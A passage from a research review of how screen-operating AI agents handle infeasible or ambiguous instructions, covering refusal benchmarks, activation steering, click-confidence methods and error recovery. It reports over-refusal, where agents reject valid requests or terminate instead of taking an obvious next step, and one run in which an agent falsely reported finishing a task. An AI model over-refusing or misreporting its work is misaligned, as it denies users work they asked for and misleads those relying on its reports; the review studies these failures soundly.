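Even the plainest version refused far more often than the 38.9% that Xie and colleagues measured when the same model had to produce a location. Asking whether the target exists separately from where it is therefore seems to help, although the two teams used different prompts and nobody reported a false-alarm rate for the original figure. The extra rules in the last row, which include an instruction to answer yes if there is even slight evidence that the request can be carried out, cut false alarms to about 17 items. The refusal rates are harder to rank because the best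 and worst differ by only about five items.

Kwak and colleagues chose the last version because users dislike an agent that rejects valid requests. How much this matters depends on how common no-match instructions are. If m is their share of all instructions, r the refusal rate on them and f the false-alarm rate, the share of refusals that are justified is

rm / (rm + f(1 − m)).

On OSWorld-G, where 9.6% of instructions have no matching control, about 69% of the chosen version's refusals are justified. If only 1% of instructions had no match, that share would fall to 17%. A check that does well on a benchmark with many impossible requests could therefore annoy users in daily use, especially if each refusal ends the task.

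*VenusBench-GD* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test. Of its 6,166 instructions for web, phone and desktop screens, 900 have no valid target. To make them, the team took instructions that matched an element and changed the type, text, position or appearance they described until nothing on the screen fit. The test prompt includes [-1, -1] as the answer for tasks that can't be done.

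Of 18 models specialised in operating screens, 13 scored zero on these items, and the best got 51.3%. General models did better, but their scores varied widely. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored highest, correctly refusing 78.1% of the items. Qwen3-VL-8B got 63.8%, while the larger Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B got only 25.6%. People beat the best model by 17.8 points, which would put them at about 96%.

The refusal score needs to be read alongside the others, because a program that answered [-1, -1] to everything would get all 900 refusal items right and score 14.6% overall. GPT-4o (11.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (14.3%) both scored lower than that overall, so their refusal scores of 43.0% and 40.7% are weak evidence that they can tell a missing control from one they failed to find. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often models refused valid instructions.

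In a typical error reported for the benchmark, the instruction asks for the text "2:35 PM" in the upper right corner, but the text is in the upper left. Models tend to click in the upper right anyway or choose some other object. Under the benchmark's rule, clicking the actual "2:35 PM" would also be wrong.

### Feasible and conflicting versions of the same task

ConflictGUI, a benchmark Huang and colleagues released in September 2026, tests whole agents instead of grounding models. An agent can click, scroll, type or terminate, and the only correct response to an infeasible instruction is to terminate with a failure status.

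The team started from screenshots, instructions and recorded actions in three collections of Android tasks. Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrote the instructions, adding exactly one conflict to each and leaving the screenshot unchanged. Every conflicting instruction is therefore paired with a feasible one for the same screen, so an agent can't pass by learning to stop on certain screens. Two annotators checked every item. A third reviewed 100 items of each type, and 95 of one type and 98 of the other passed.

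An instruction can contradict itself or what is on the screen. A self-contradictory instruction may rule out the action it requests ("Click the Outlook icon, but do not touch the screen"), give a purpose the action can't achieve ("Click the BBC News icon to send an email") or describe an impossible object, such as a circular button shaped like a square. An instruction that contradicts the screen may specify a red Aqua Mail icon when the icon is blue, the second product when only one is shown, or an item under $500 when the only item costs $842.03.

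Huang and colleagues set aside 300 pairs of each type to tune their own method. The test set has 1,800 feasible instructions, 822 instructions that contradict themselves, and 874 that contradict the screen.

GPT-5 carried out 76.2% of the feasible instructions correctly but stopped in only 1.1% of cases where the instruction contradicted the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 69.7% correctly and stopped in 11.5% of the contradictory cases. When the instruction contradicted itself, GPT-5 stopped in 4.4% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 31.5%.

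The team then added a short prompt with instructions to check that the request was logical and agreed with the visual evidence, and to terminate if the request contradicted itself or the target didn't match. On instructions that contradicted the screen, GPT-5's score rose to 48.4% and Claude's to 42.2%. On feasible tasks, GPT-5's score did not change and Claude's fell by 2.5 points.

If the models couldn't see the conflicts, a few sentences of prompting could hardly have had this effect. But the prompt contains both a reminder to check the target and a rule that a mismatch should end the task. Without that rule, an agent might notice that the Aqua Mail icon is blue and click it anyway, as many people would. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of better checking from that of learning the rule, so the 1.1% is an unreliable guide to what GPT-5 can detect.

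The benchmark also counts how often an agent performs the type of action that the feasible partner required, such as a click. GPT-5 did this in 74.4% of screen conflicts without the prompt and 35.4% with it. Without the prompt, about a quarter of its responses were neither that type of action nor a correct termination. Some may have been sensible, such as scrolling to look for the second product, but the published scores don't break them down.

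### What refusal training carries over

UI-Venus-1.5 is a useful test of whether a "not here" output is enough, because its developers trained it to return [-1, -1] when the target is missing and report especially strong results on refusal items. When Huang and colleagues ran it as an agent, it terminated on only 2% of instructions that contradicted the screen, and on 4% with the added prompt, so learning to refuse in one answer format did little to help it refuse in another.

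Scores on the VenusBench-GD refusal items also vary with the format. Zhou and colleagues measured 63.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, whereas Huang and colleagues, who ran it as an agent, got 19.2%. UI-TARS-1.5 scored 0.2% in the first study and 26.8% in the second. A refusal score therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and output format, and it may not hold once a developer builds the model into a different agent.

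### Noticing a conflict and acting on it

One of the two agent failures Huang and colleagues describe is premise-blind execution, in which the agent never checks the request. For example, when Qwen3-VL-4B was told to click a calculator's AC button to save the results, it clicked the button because it was visible, even though AC clears the entry.

In awareness-action mismatch, the agent mentions the conflict in its written reasoning and then acts as if there were none. One task was to choose a square canvas of 1024 × 1024 pixels in the drawing app Sketchar. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote that no option had that label, called "Square" the closest match and clicked it, although that canvas was 1920 × 1920. The paper gives examples of both patterns but no counts, so it is unclear which is more common.

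Newer models show a comparable gap outside screen control. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini and GPT-6-Luna on engineering problems about beams and disks. Half of the problems described something beyond a mechanical limit. The models accepted some of these flawed problems when asked for a full answer, but rejected all of those same problems when asked only whether they were feasible. The feasibility question is a separate task, so the result doesn't prove that the models had noticed the flaws while writing their full answers. It is consistent with the advantage Kwak and colleagues got from a separate check.

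The ConflictGUI scores for screen agents come from models that developers have since replaced, and training is changing too. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding infeasible instructions to the grounding data as deliberately difficult examples. When UI-Venus-2's developers grade practice runs, they mark a run as failed if the agent doesn't recognise that a task is impossible.

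### How ConflictGuard steers an agent towards stopping

Huang and colleagues also built ConflictGuard, a method meant to close the gap between noticing and acting without retraining the model. It combines the added prompt with a change to the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each piece of text. Adding a fixed list of numbers to an activation can shift what the model writes next. The method has four steps, and the first two happen in advance.

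1. The team feeds the model both versions of each reserved pair and records the activation just before the model begins its answer. Subtracting the feasible version's activation from the conflicting version's leaves the change that the conflict caused. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, reduces these differences to one direction d for each type of conflict.
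2. The team takes feasible instructions and forces two endings on each. One ending calls the instruction contradictory and terminates, and the other calls it valid and clicks. The contrast between them gives a second direction, v, which leads from executing towards terminating.
3. While the agent runs, a program compares the current activation h with each conflict direction, using the cosine similarity cos(h, d). For Qwen3-VL-8B, a similarity above 0.10 with either direction counts as a conflict.
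4. If there is a conflict, the program replaces h with h + αv in a range of layers. For Qwen3-VL-8B, α is 6 and the layers are 20 to 35. Otherwise, the activations stay as they are.

The table gives success rates in per cent, rounded, on instructions that contradict the screen and on feasible ones.

| Model | Screen conflicts, unchanged | With prompt only | With ConflictGuard | Feasible, unchanged | Feasible, with ConflictGuard |
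|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 2 | 4 | 67 | 75 | 71 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 5 | 24 | 43 | 78 | 77 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 7 | 28 | 50 | 75 | 70 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13 | 42 | 71 | 74 | 71 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 37 | 71 | 77 | 76 |

Averaged over both conflict types, success rose from 6.9% to 58.6%, while success on feasible tasks fell from 75.8% to 73.2%. Detecting the conflict first is essential, because when the team applied the shift to every instruction, success on feasible tasks dropped to 46.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 29.2% for UI-TARS-1.5.

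The result for UI-Venus is the most striking because the prompt alone barely changed its behaviour. The model mostly acted the same way on feasible and conflicting instructions, but its activations evidently differed between them. This does not establish that it noticed the conflict, since the method needs only a consistent numerical difference.

Part of that difference may come from the wording of the instructions. By definition, conflicts with the screen can be detected only from the screenshot. Yet using a simple classifier that read only the instruction raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success on these conflicts from 13.2% to 22.3%, while lowering its success on feasible tasks by 1.9 points. So the models that rewrote the instructions seem to have left some clues in the wording.

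Results on other datasets suggest that ConflictGuard relies on more than these traces. With the settings from ConflictGUI, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the VenusBench-GD refusal items from 19.2% to 73.2%. The model's success rate on GUIOdyssey, a separate set of feasible phone tasks, stayed the same. A stricter comparison would have used the feasible instructions in VenusBench-GD, which are much more similar to the refusal items.

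Ordinary fine-tuning on 3,200 examples scored higher than ConflictGuard on self-contradictory instructions (88.9% to 69.0%) but lower on instructions that conflicted with the screen (48.6% to 71.2%). In 50 longer tasks where the conflict became visible only after several steps, the fine-tuned model stopped correctly in 2%, no better than the original model. The prompt raised the rate to 12%, and ConflictGuard raised it to 36%.

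ConflictGuard needs access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't apply it to GPT-5 or Claude, though the companies that run those models could.

### Is stopping the right response?

ConflictGUI treats every conflict as a reason to end the task. This is easiest to defend when the instruction contradicts itself, such as a request to click an icon without touching the screen, which nobody can do. When the instruction contradicts what is on the screen, the right response depends on the purpose the mistaken words served in the instruction.

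"Red" in "the red Aqua Mail app icon" only helps the agent find the icon. If there is one Aqua Mail icon and it is blue, the name is enough to identify it, much as pointing at the man in the dock is enough in Donnellan's example. Opening the app is also easy to undo. But "under $500" is a condition that the user presumably cares about. An agent that put the $842.03 item in the basket would have ignored the request, even though it was the only item available. ConflictGUI counts a click as a false execution in both cases.

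In other cases, the obstacle is temporary. One instruction asks for the "Returns Accepted" tab while a dialog about resetting search filters blocks the page. Without ConflictGuard, UI-Venus clicked the option underneath. With it, the model wrote that it should press "Cancel" to close the dialog and continue, but it terminated instead. Huang and colleagues present this as a success. It looks more like awareness-action mismatch in reverse, in which the agent worked out a sensible next step and the steering stopped it from taking it.

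For the canvas, a question would probably serve the user best. A size of 1920 × 1920 may be fine for drawing practice but not for an image meant for a particular website. Ending the task with an explanation would also inform the user, but they would have to start again, whereas a question would let the agent continue from the same page.

If an agent answers or calls the user instead of terminating, the scoring program gives it credit only when its text contains one of a fixed set of expressions, such as "cannot find", "not visible" or "conflict". "I cannot find a red icon, shall I open the blue one?" therefore passes, but "The icon is blue, is that the one you mean?" fails. Agents that withhold a click because their confidence is low, or whose developers trained them to question the user about anomalies, could score badly even though they behaved well.

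A single permitted answer makes the benchmark easy to score, and stopping is a safe default when a wrong click could do damage. If a user asks to delete the red label and the only label is blue, an agent should not assume the user named the wrong colour. A better answer key would list the acceptable responses for each item, such as clicking the blue Aqua Mail icon, closing the dialog or asking about the canvas. Yuan and colleagues did something similar for duplicate controls when they accepted any click with the right outcome.

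## How sure the agent can be of its target

An agent that can stop or ask instead of clicking needs to tell doubtful clicks from safe ones, and coordinates alone don't show the difference. Researchers estimate confidence in a click in three main ways. They read the probabilities the model assigned to the coordinate digits, have the model predict the click location several times and measure how far apart the predictions are, or ask the model to state its confidence.

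Confidence values can rank an agent's clicks, with wrong clicks tending to get lower values than right ones. They can also be calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80% of the clicks with 80% confidence are right. Ranking is enough for abstention, where the agent withholds the clicks with the lowest confidence. The agent needs calibrated values to weigh the risk of a click against the nuisance of a question. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong click has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

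### Reading the digits

A grounding model usually writes its coordinates as text, one digit at a time. At each position k it gives every possible next token v a probability p_k(v), and the entropy

H(p_k) = −Σ p_k(v) log p_k(v)

measures how undecided it is. The entropy is 0 when one digit is certain and 2.30 when all ten digits are equally likely.

Averaging token probabilities over the whole reply is misleading, because most of the reply is formatting or reasoning that doesn't affect where the click lands. MAI-UI-8B had an average token probability of 93.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software, but only 49.4% of its clicks were right.

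Averaging over the coordinate digits alone works better, but it gives uncertainty in the last digit the same weight as uncertainty in the first. Suppose the horizontal coordinate runs from 0 to 1000. If a model is uncertain between 502 and 508, it will probably hit the same button either way. If it is uncertain between 502 and 602, the points are a tenth of the screen's width apart and probably belong to different controls.

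Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, therefore weight each digit's entropy by its place value. Their score, PACE (Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy), is

PACE = −Σ v_k H(p_k) / Σ v_k

where v_k is 100 for the hundreds digit, 10 for the tens and 1 for the units, and the sums run over both coordinates. The minus sign makes a higher score mean more confidence. The hundreds digits carry 90% of the weight.

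They illustrate this with two clicks by the agent EvoCUA-8B in the statistics program Stata. In the correct click, the units digit was almost random (entropy 2.29), but the hundreds digit was nearly settled (0.19). The wrong click had the reverse pattern, with 0.27 for the units and 2.06 for the hundreds. A plain average wrongly rates the correct click as more uncertain, at 1.41 against 0.92. Weighting the digits by place value corrects the order, giving 0.35 for the correct click and 1.90 for the wrong one. When asked whether its click was right, the model gave "true" a probability of 0.98 both times.

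The table gives AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro for three agents.

| Confidence value | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rates itself from 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the click is right | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| Spread of ten samples (SafeGround) | 0.704 | 0.683 | 0.802 |
| Digit entropy, plain average | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
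| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

Most of the gain comes from looking only at the coordinate digits. Place weights add about 0.02 on average here and more on the easier ScreenSpot-v2. PACE also adds almost no computation, since the model computes these probabilities anyway, while the sampling method needs ten extra answers.

When EvoCUA executed only the half of its clicks that PACE ranked highest, 81.0% were right, and withholding the other half stopped 78.6% of the wrong clicks. These results can't cover all of ScreenSpot-Pro, because EvoCUA gets 35.2% of that benchmark right, so even with a perfect ranking, at most 70.4% of the higher-ranked half would be right. Together, the 81.0% and 78.6% figures imply that EvoCUA was right on about 56% of the clicks that Li and colleagues scored. Its accuracy was probably higher on these clicks because they left out answers that didn't have exactly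 three separate digits per coordinate.

High confidence doesn't always mean high accuracy either. For UI-TARS-7B-SFT, only 46.0% of the most confident twentieth of clicks were right.

On ScreenSpot-v2, withholding 30% of EvoCUA's clicks stopped 72.2% of the wrong ones. EvoCUA's overall accuracy is 91.0%, so about 9 clicks in 100 are wrong. Withholding 30 of those 100 would stop six or seven wrong clicks and about 23 correct ones. If the agent asked about every withheld click, most of its questions would be unnecessary.

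PACE only ranks clicks and doesn't give the probability that a click is right. It also needs a model that writes coordinates on a fixed scale, with each digit as a separate token, and a developer who can see the token probabilities. The last requirement excludes the main commercial models, since OpenAI's reasoning models, Anthropic's models and Google's Gemini 3 series don't provide those probabilities.

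### Sampling the same click ten times

One way to estimate a model's confidence without access to its internals is to sample its answer repeatedly. *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, a 2025 paper, builds on the observation that where these answers fall on the screen reveals the model's implicit confidence. In *SafeGround*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2026) use this signal in a rule for accepting or withholding clicks.

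SafeGround first runs the model ten times on the same screenshot and instruction, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. It divides the screen into small squares and counts the clicks in each. It then discards squares with no more than 30% as many clicks as the fullest square, and merges the remaining neighbouring squares into regions. Each region's score S is the average share of the clicks per square, and dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives p₁, p₂ and so on.

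Three measures describe the spread:

- the closeness of the top two regions, 1 − (S₁ − S₂)/S₁
- the entropy of the shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1
- the lack of concentration, 1 − Σ pᵢ²

The final uncertainty U is a weighted sum of the three measures, with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose "click Delete" matches three links and the ten clicks split 4, 3 and 3, with the clicks on each link all in one square. The measures are 0.75, 0.99 and 0.66, so U is 0.74. If all ten clicks land on one link, U is 0.02. A split of nine to one also gives 0.02, because the single click is left out. A second link therefore raises U only if several clicks land on it.

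The next step is to choose a threshold τ and accept only clicks with U ≤ τ. SafeGround sets τ using held-out examples with known answers. The quantity it limits is the false discovery rate, the share of wrong clicks among those it accepts:

FDR(τ) = (number of accepted clicks that are wrong) / (number of accepted clicks).

Suppose a threshold accepts 40 of 100 held-out clicks, the program withholds the other 60, and 8 of the accepted clicks are wrong. The false discovery rate is 8/40, or 20%. But 40 clicks are a small sample, and the observed rate may be low by chance. SafeGround therefore calculates the highest true rate that would produce 8 or fewer errors in 40 clicks at least 5% of the time, which is about 33%. A developer could use this threshold if they tolerate 34% wrong clicks, but not if they tolerate only 25%. With 80 errors in 400 accepted clicks, the observed rate would be the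 same, but the upper limit would fall to about 24%.

SafeGround tries every threshold and keeps the loosest one whose upper limit is low enough. If none qualifies, it reports that the model can't meet the target, which is useful to know before deploying an agent.

The proof covers only a single threshold fixed in advance, though, and testing many makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. In 100 random splits of ScreenSpot-Pro, the average share of wrong clicks still stayed under the chosen limit for every model. The guarantee also assumes that new requests resemble the held-out ones. If every held-out instruction has a single matching control, the guarantee doesn't extend to a page with three Delete links.

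### What SafeGround achieved

Wang and colleagues sent the withheld clicks to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro. Holo1.5-7B alone was right on 52.4% of the test items, and Gemini alone on 53.3%. The combination was right on 58.7% when at most 34% of the clicks accepted from Holo were allowed to be wrong. It can beat both models because they fail on different items.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B rose from 41.6% to 53.7% at the same limit, which is about what Gemini achieves without it. GTA1-7B couldn't meet any limit below 46%.

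SafeGround withholds a smaller share of clicks when the error limit is looser. If Holo gets 52.4% of all items right and at least 66% of its accepted clicks must be right, SafeGround can accept at most 79% of Holo's clicks and must withhold at least 21%. For UI-TARS, the minimum withheld is 37%. The real shares must be higher, because SafeGround also withholds some correct clicks based on its uncertainty score.

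Even the strictest limit in the accuracy comparison, 34%, is very loose for an agent that deletes things or makes payments. Passing a click to a stronger model such as Gemini also helps only when the first model misread the screen, not when it's unclear which label the user wants to delete.

The measure that compares the top two regions is the one meant to detect rival targets, such as the two identical exit buttons in Wang and colleagues' example. Used alone, it predicted errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63 for Holo1.5-7B and 0.48, slightly worse than chance, for GUI-Actor-2VL-7B. It was the best of the three measures for GTA1, but its AUROC was still only 0.62. Either the measure is weak or close calls between two regions cause few of the errors on this benchmark, but these results don't show which.

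### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can write a confidence value next to its coordinates, but without special training the value tends to be too high. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, present a training method called HyperClick that rewards a model for stating a suitable confidence. The reward has three parts, for the right format, for a click inside the annotated box, and for the confidence value c:

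R = 1 − (c − C)²

C is the value the model should have output. Outside the box it is 0. Inside, it follows the same distance formula as the training score of Li Chen and colleagues, exp(−½[(Δx/σx)² + (Δy/σy)²]), which is 1 at the centre and falls towards the edges. C falls faster than that score because its σx and σy are a quarter of the box's width and height instead of half. For a click halfway along the box's left edge, C is 0.14, even though the click would work. The model therefore learns to predict how central its click is, which is related to, but different from, its chance of being right.

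The team also tried a simpler version in which C is 1 anywhere inside the box. Under that rule, a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If the chance is one third, stating 0.33 scores 0.78 on average, while stating 1 scores 0.33. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 was 92.7% with the simpler version and 93.7% with the graded one.

The confidence reward can't work alone because a wrong click with a stated confidence of 0 earns the full reward. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model with only this reward, it learned to miss the target, and its accuracy was 2.1%.

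Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, calculated over groups of clicks with similar confidence, with larger groups given more weight. On ScreenSpot-Pro, it was 0.249 for HyperClick-7B and between 0.481 and 0.631 for three models without this training. That is a large improvement, but a stated confidence that is off by 25 percentage points on average is too rough to decide whether to risk a deletion.

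### Whether the best method stays the best

Each of these teams tested its own method on a few models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods on four open models and four datasets, and eight of them on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It ranked the methods by AUROC for each pairing of model and dataset, then measured how well the rankings agreed, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

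| What changes | Average agreement of rankings |
|---|---|
| Dataset, with the same open model | 0.79 |
| Open model, with the same dataset | 0.69 |
| From an open model to a commercial one, with the same dataset | 0.08 |

A developer who finds a good method for one open model can probably keep using it on a new kind of software, but has to search again when moving to a commercial model. Across the 12 comparisons in the last row, agreement ranged from −0.76 to 0.88, so relying on an open model's ranking can be worse than having no ranking.

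On open models, the best methods used the model's internal activations. Most of these train a small classifier on clicks known to be right or wrong, and methods of this type came first in 13 of the 16 pairings. Commercial models don't reveal their activations.

Sampling was less dependable. Checking whether five sampled clicks agreed gave an AUROC of about 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, but 0.50, no better than chance, for the 72-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sampling is not very informative when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, which could explain the larger model's result. The test also used only five samples, while SafeGround uses ten.

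Stated confidence varied even more. On ScreenSpot-v2 its AUROC was 0.966 for Gemini, 0.556 for GPT-5.4 and 0.524 for Claude. The Gemini result calls for some caution. Gemini got only 44.7% of these items right in this test, while the open models got 88% to 96%, so many of its errors may have been unusually easy to notice. Kumar and colleagues allowed each model only one attempt, without tools. GPT-5.4 scored 36.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro this way, compared with 85.4% when it can crop and zoom. Nobody knows whether the same confidence methods would do best in that more realistic setting.

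### Counting outcomes instead of pixels

All of these methods treat the annotated box as the only right answer, and the sampling and digit methods measure uncertainty about the target's location on the screen. The user cares about uncertainty in the outcome, which differs from uncertainty about location when the screen has copies of a control.

The table applies SafeGround's formula to three cases, again assuming that all clicks on a link fall in the same square. In the last two cases, the user is equally likely to mean any of the three labels.

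| Page and sampled clicks | SafeGround uncertainty | Share of samples with the commonest outcome | Chance of deleting the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "bug" remains, with two Delete links; clicks split 5 and 5 | 0.70 | 100% | 100% |
| Three labels with one link each; clicks split 4, 3 and 3 | 0.74 | 40% | 33% |
| The same three labels; all ten clicks on the top link | 0.02 | 100% | 33% |

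Uncertainty is almost the same on the first two pages, even though every click on the first page does what the user wants. A threshold strict enough to stop the agent on the second page would probably stop it on the first too, and the user would have to answer a pointless question.

The remedy for this is to add up the probability of every place that leads to the same outcome. If o(s, p) is again the outcome of clicking point p in state s, as Yuan and colleagues define it, the probability of an outcome o is

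P(o) = Σ P(p), summed over all points p with o(s, p) = o.

On the first page, each of the two links has a probability of 0.5, but both delete "bug", so that outcome has a probability of 1. On the second page, each link deletes a different label, so adding up the probabilities for each outcome changes nothing and the agent remains unsure.

Counting clicks by outcome instead of by location can also change which control the agent should click. Suppose "bug" has two Delete links and "question" has one, and three of the ten clicks land on each "bug" link and four on the "question" link. The "question" link gets the most clicks, but six of the ten clicks would delete "bug".

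PACE has a related problem with neighbouring controls. If the three links are at heights 310, 350 and 390 on the scale of 0 to 1000, all equally likely and with every other digit certain, only the tens digit of the height is in doubt. The weighted entropy is then about 0.05, well below the 0.35 of the correct click in Stata. If the links are at 370, 410 and 450 instead, the request is just as ambiguous, but the hundreds digit is also uncertain, and the figure rises to about 0.32 if the model goes on to write a 4. Li and colleagues' results fit this, since the plain average was better than PACE at detecting misses of less than 50 pixels for two of their three main agents.

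Distance is a poor measure of harm for the same reason. Kumar and colleagues grade a wrong click by its distance from the target, relative to the target's size. They note that a near miss may be recoverable, but on the settings page a near miss deletes the wrong label.

They also drew circles around clicks, large enough to contain the target's centre 90% of the time. Even on ScreenSpot-v2, using one fixed radius for each open model, the radii ranged from 132 to 269 pixels. If the three Delete links are 40 pixels apart, a circle that size around the middle one includes them all.

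### What adding up outcomes can't fix

In the last row of the table, the model always clicks the top link. Its samples agree on where to click and on the outcome, but it deletes the wrong label two times out of three. The samples show what the model tends to do, so they cannot be used to tell a fixed habit from knowledge of what the user wants.

Some methods in Kumar and colleagues' comparison reword the instruction or slightly alter the screenshot's colour, noise or compression, then check whether the click moves. A model that always chooses the top link would pass these checks, because none of them changes which link is on top. An agent could instead list every control that fits the instruction, group them by outcome, and use the conversation to judge how likely the user is to want each outcome. This would expose the ambiguity even if the model strongly favoured the top link, provided it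 found all three links.

HyperClick's training could in principle teach a model the same thing. Suppose the examples included many pages with three equally suitable links, one of which was annotated at random as the target. A model that always clicked the centre of the top link would get the highest reward by outputting a confidence of one third. But if two links led to the same outcome, the model would learn to output one half, even though either click would be fine. A reward based on outcomes would avoid that mistake.

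An agent also needs to know which controls do the same thing before it clicks them. Links are the easiest case, because two links to the same address lead to the same page. On the Gitea pages where Yuan and colleagues' tests were most repeatable, 774 targets didn't match their box in some way, and 566 of these had a duplicate link. A web agent that can read the page's code could find such duplicates without clicking anything, but only if the code includes the link addresses. In Mind2Web, a set of saved web pages without them, Yuan and colleagues could identify equivalent controls for only 1.3% of 4,838 clicks.

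Buttons are harder because their effects may appear only after several steps. In Gitea, three Delete links open dialogs that look alike. A program that compares only the dialogs will treat the links as equivalent, add their probabilities together, and report complete certainty. The outcome it compares has to include which label is eventually deleted.

### No test on ambiguous instructions

None of the four confidence studies tests its methods on instructions chosen for being ambiguous. They use ordinary grounding benchmarks, which mix small targets, unfamiliar icons and any ambiguous wording their builders overlooked. A good AUROC on these benchmarks shows that a score can predict when a model will miss the annotated box, but not that the score rises when the user's words fit several controls.

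Kumar and colleagues checked whether a looser definition of a correct click would change their results. They enlarged every target box by 5 and then 10 pixels, and the best method stayed the same in all 16 pairings of open models and datasets. This check accounts for clicks that land just outside a button, but not for clicks on a duplicate button elsewhere on the page.

Researchers working on text-only models have begun to study ambiguity separately. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) is about uncertainty caused by ambiguous questions, and *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) is about how ambiguity affects the use of uncertainty to predict errors.

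Yuan and colleagues' Gitea set could be used to test confidence scores for clicks directly. It separates instructions that match several copies of a target with the same outcome from those that match copies with different outcomes. A useful confidence score should be high for most of the first group and low for most of the second. Models do poorly on both groups when scored by whether a click lands in the annotated box, so a confidence score that only predicts this result would probably not distinguish the groups well.

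## What acting on the wrong target costs

How sure an agent needs to be before it clicks depends on what a wrong click would do. Some wrong clicks do nothing, while others permanently delete something.

### Four kinds of consequence

| Consequence | Example | What it takes to put right |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The agent clicks the word "duplicate", which is plain text | Another click |
| A detour the agent can undo | The agent opens the wrong label's page | The back button |
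| A silent error that someone finds later | The agent puts a meeting in the wrong calendar | Finding the mistake and redoing every step that relied on it |
| Harm nobody can undo | The agent deletes the wrong label, or pays or emails the wrong person | Limiting the damage |

A mistake can move down this table as the task continues. On the settings page, clicking the wrong Delete link only opens a dialog, and "Cancel" closes it without changing anything. Once the agent confirms, the label is deleted, and creating a new one with the same name doesn't restore it to the issues that had it. Similarly, the wrong dish in a shopping basket does no harm until the agent places the order.

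OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often a screen-based agent makes the more serious mistakes. OpenAI ran the model behind Operator, its browser agent, without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

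- an email to the wrong recipient
- the wrong item in a food order
- two cases of wrongly removing email labels in bulk
- a medication reminder with the wrong date

The email and the food order clearly had the wrong target. The reminder had a wrong value, and the label removals could have been either a wrong target or too broad an action. With only five errors in 100 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The system card doesn't say whether the requests were ambiguous or the model misread clear ones, so we can't tell how many of the five errors asking for clarification would have prevented.

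OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase, which it estimates cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. On 607 test tasks, the model asked in 92% of cases that called for a confirmation. OpenAI reports 94% for a later version, which asked before every financial transaction in the test. The user still has to spot a wrong name in the confirmation.

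### Why a wrong click goes unnoticed

A click on the wrong control is usually harder to notice than a click that does nothing, because the screen changes and often looks the way the agent expected. The lookalike Delete dialogs are one example. Another is a spreadsheet filled with last year's sales figures instead of this year's, which looks just as complete. The agent's next steps then build on the mistake. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes how an unverified assumption at step two can support so many later inferences that the agent loses track of the system's actual state.

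In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how long such errors stay hidden. They ran six agents on long desktop tasks, many involving several applications, with access to both the screen and the command line. Because they had computed the correct value for every step, they could trace each of 619 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 78.1% of cases, the error became visible three or more steps later, and the median delay was 17 steps. The agents had access to only their 20 most recent screenshots, so the screenshot showing the cause was often gone by the time the error surfaced.

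In one run, the user asked for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent, Kimi-K3, failed to open the order history at step 3 but continued. The error became visible at step 43, when Kimi-K3 falsely reported that it had finished.

Most of the failures began with a wrong decision rather than a badly aimed click. For example, agents chose records from the wrong year or created events in the wrong calendar application. These are still wrong targets, even if the agent clicked where it intended. But the sample contains only failed runs, and only mistakes that the agent had not undone. The 17 steps therefore describe mistakes that ruin a task, and agents may catch many other wrong clicks immediately.

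Hu and colleagues then placed agents in 2,250 of these faulty states, up to 25 steps after the original mistake, without telling them that anything was wrong. No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors at any delay. No agent completed more than 25.5% of the tasks at any delay, even with three attempts at each. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of ordinary tasks in a related benchmark but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. The comparison is slightly unfair to Kimi-K3, because it had already failed all of these tasks once.

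Fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on examples of successful recoveries raised the share of errors it noticed from 19.9% to 35.2%.

### Getting back from a wrong state

An agent that notices a mistake still has to reverse it. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park et al., 2026) tested this on OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, two collections of desktop tasks. The researchers let each agent complete tasks normally and kept the runs whose recorded actions succeeded again in three replays. For each test, they replayed one of these runs partway, then instructed the same model to go off course. Most models took one wrong step in the short version of the test and five in a longer one.

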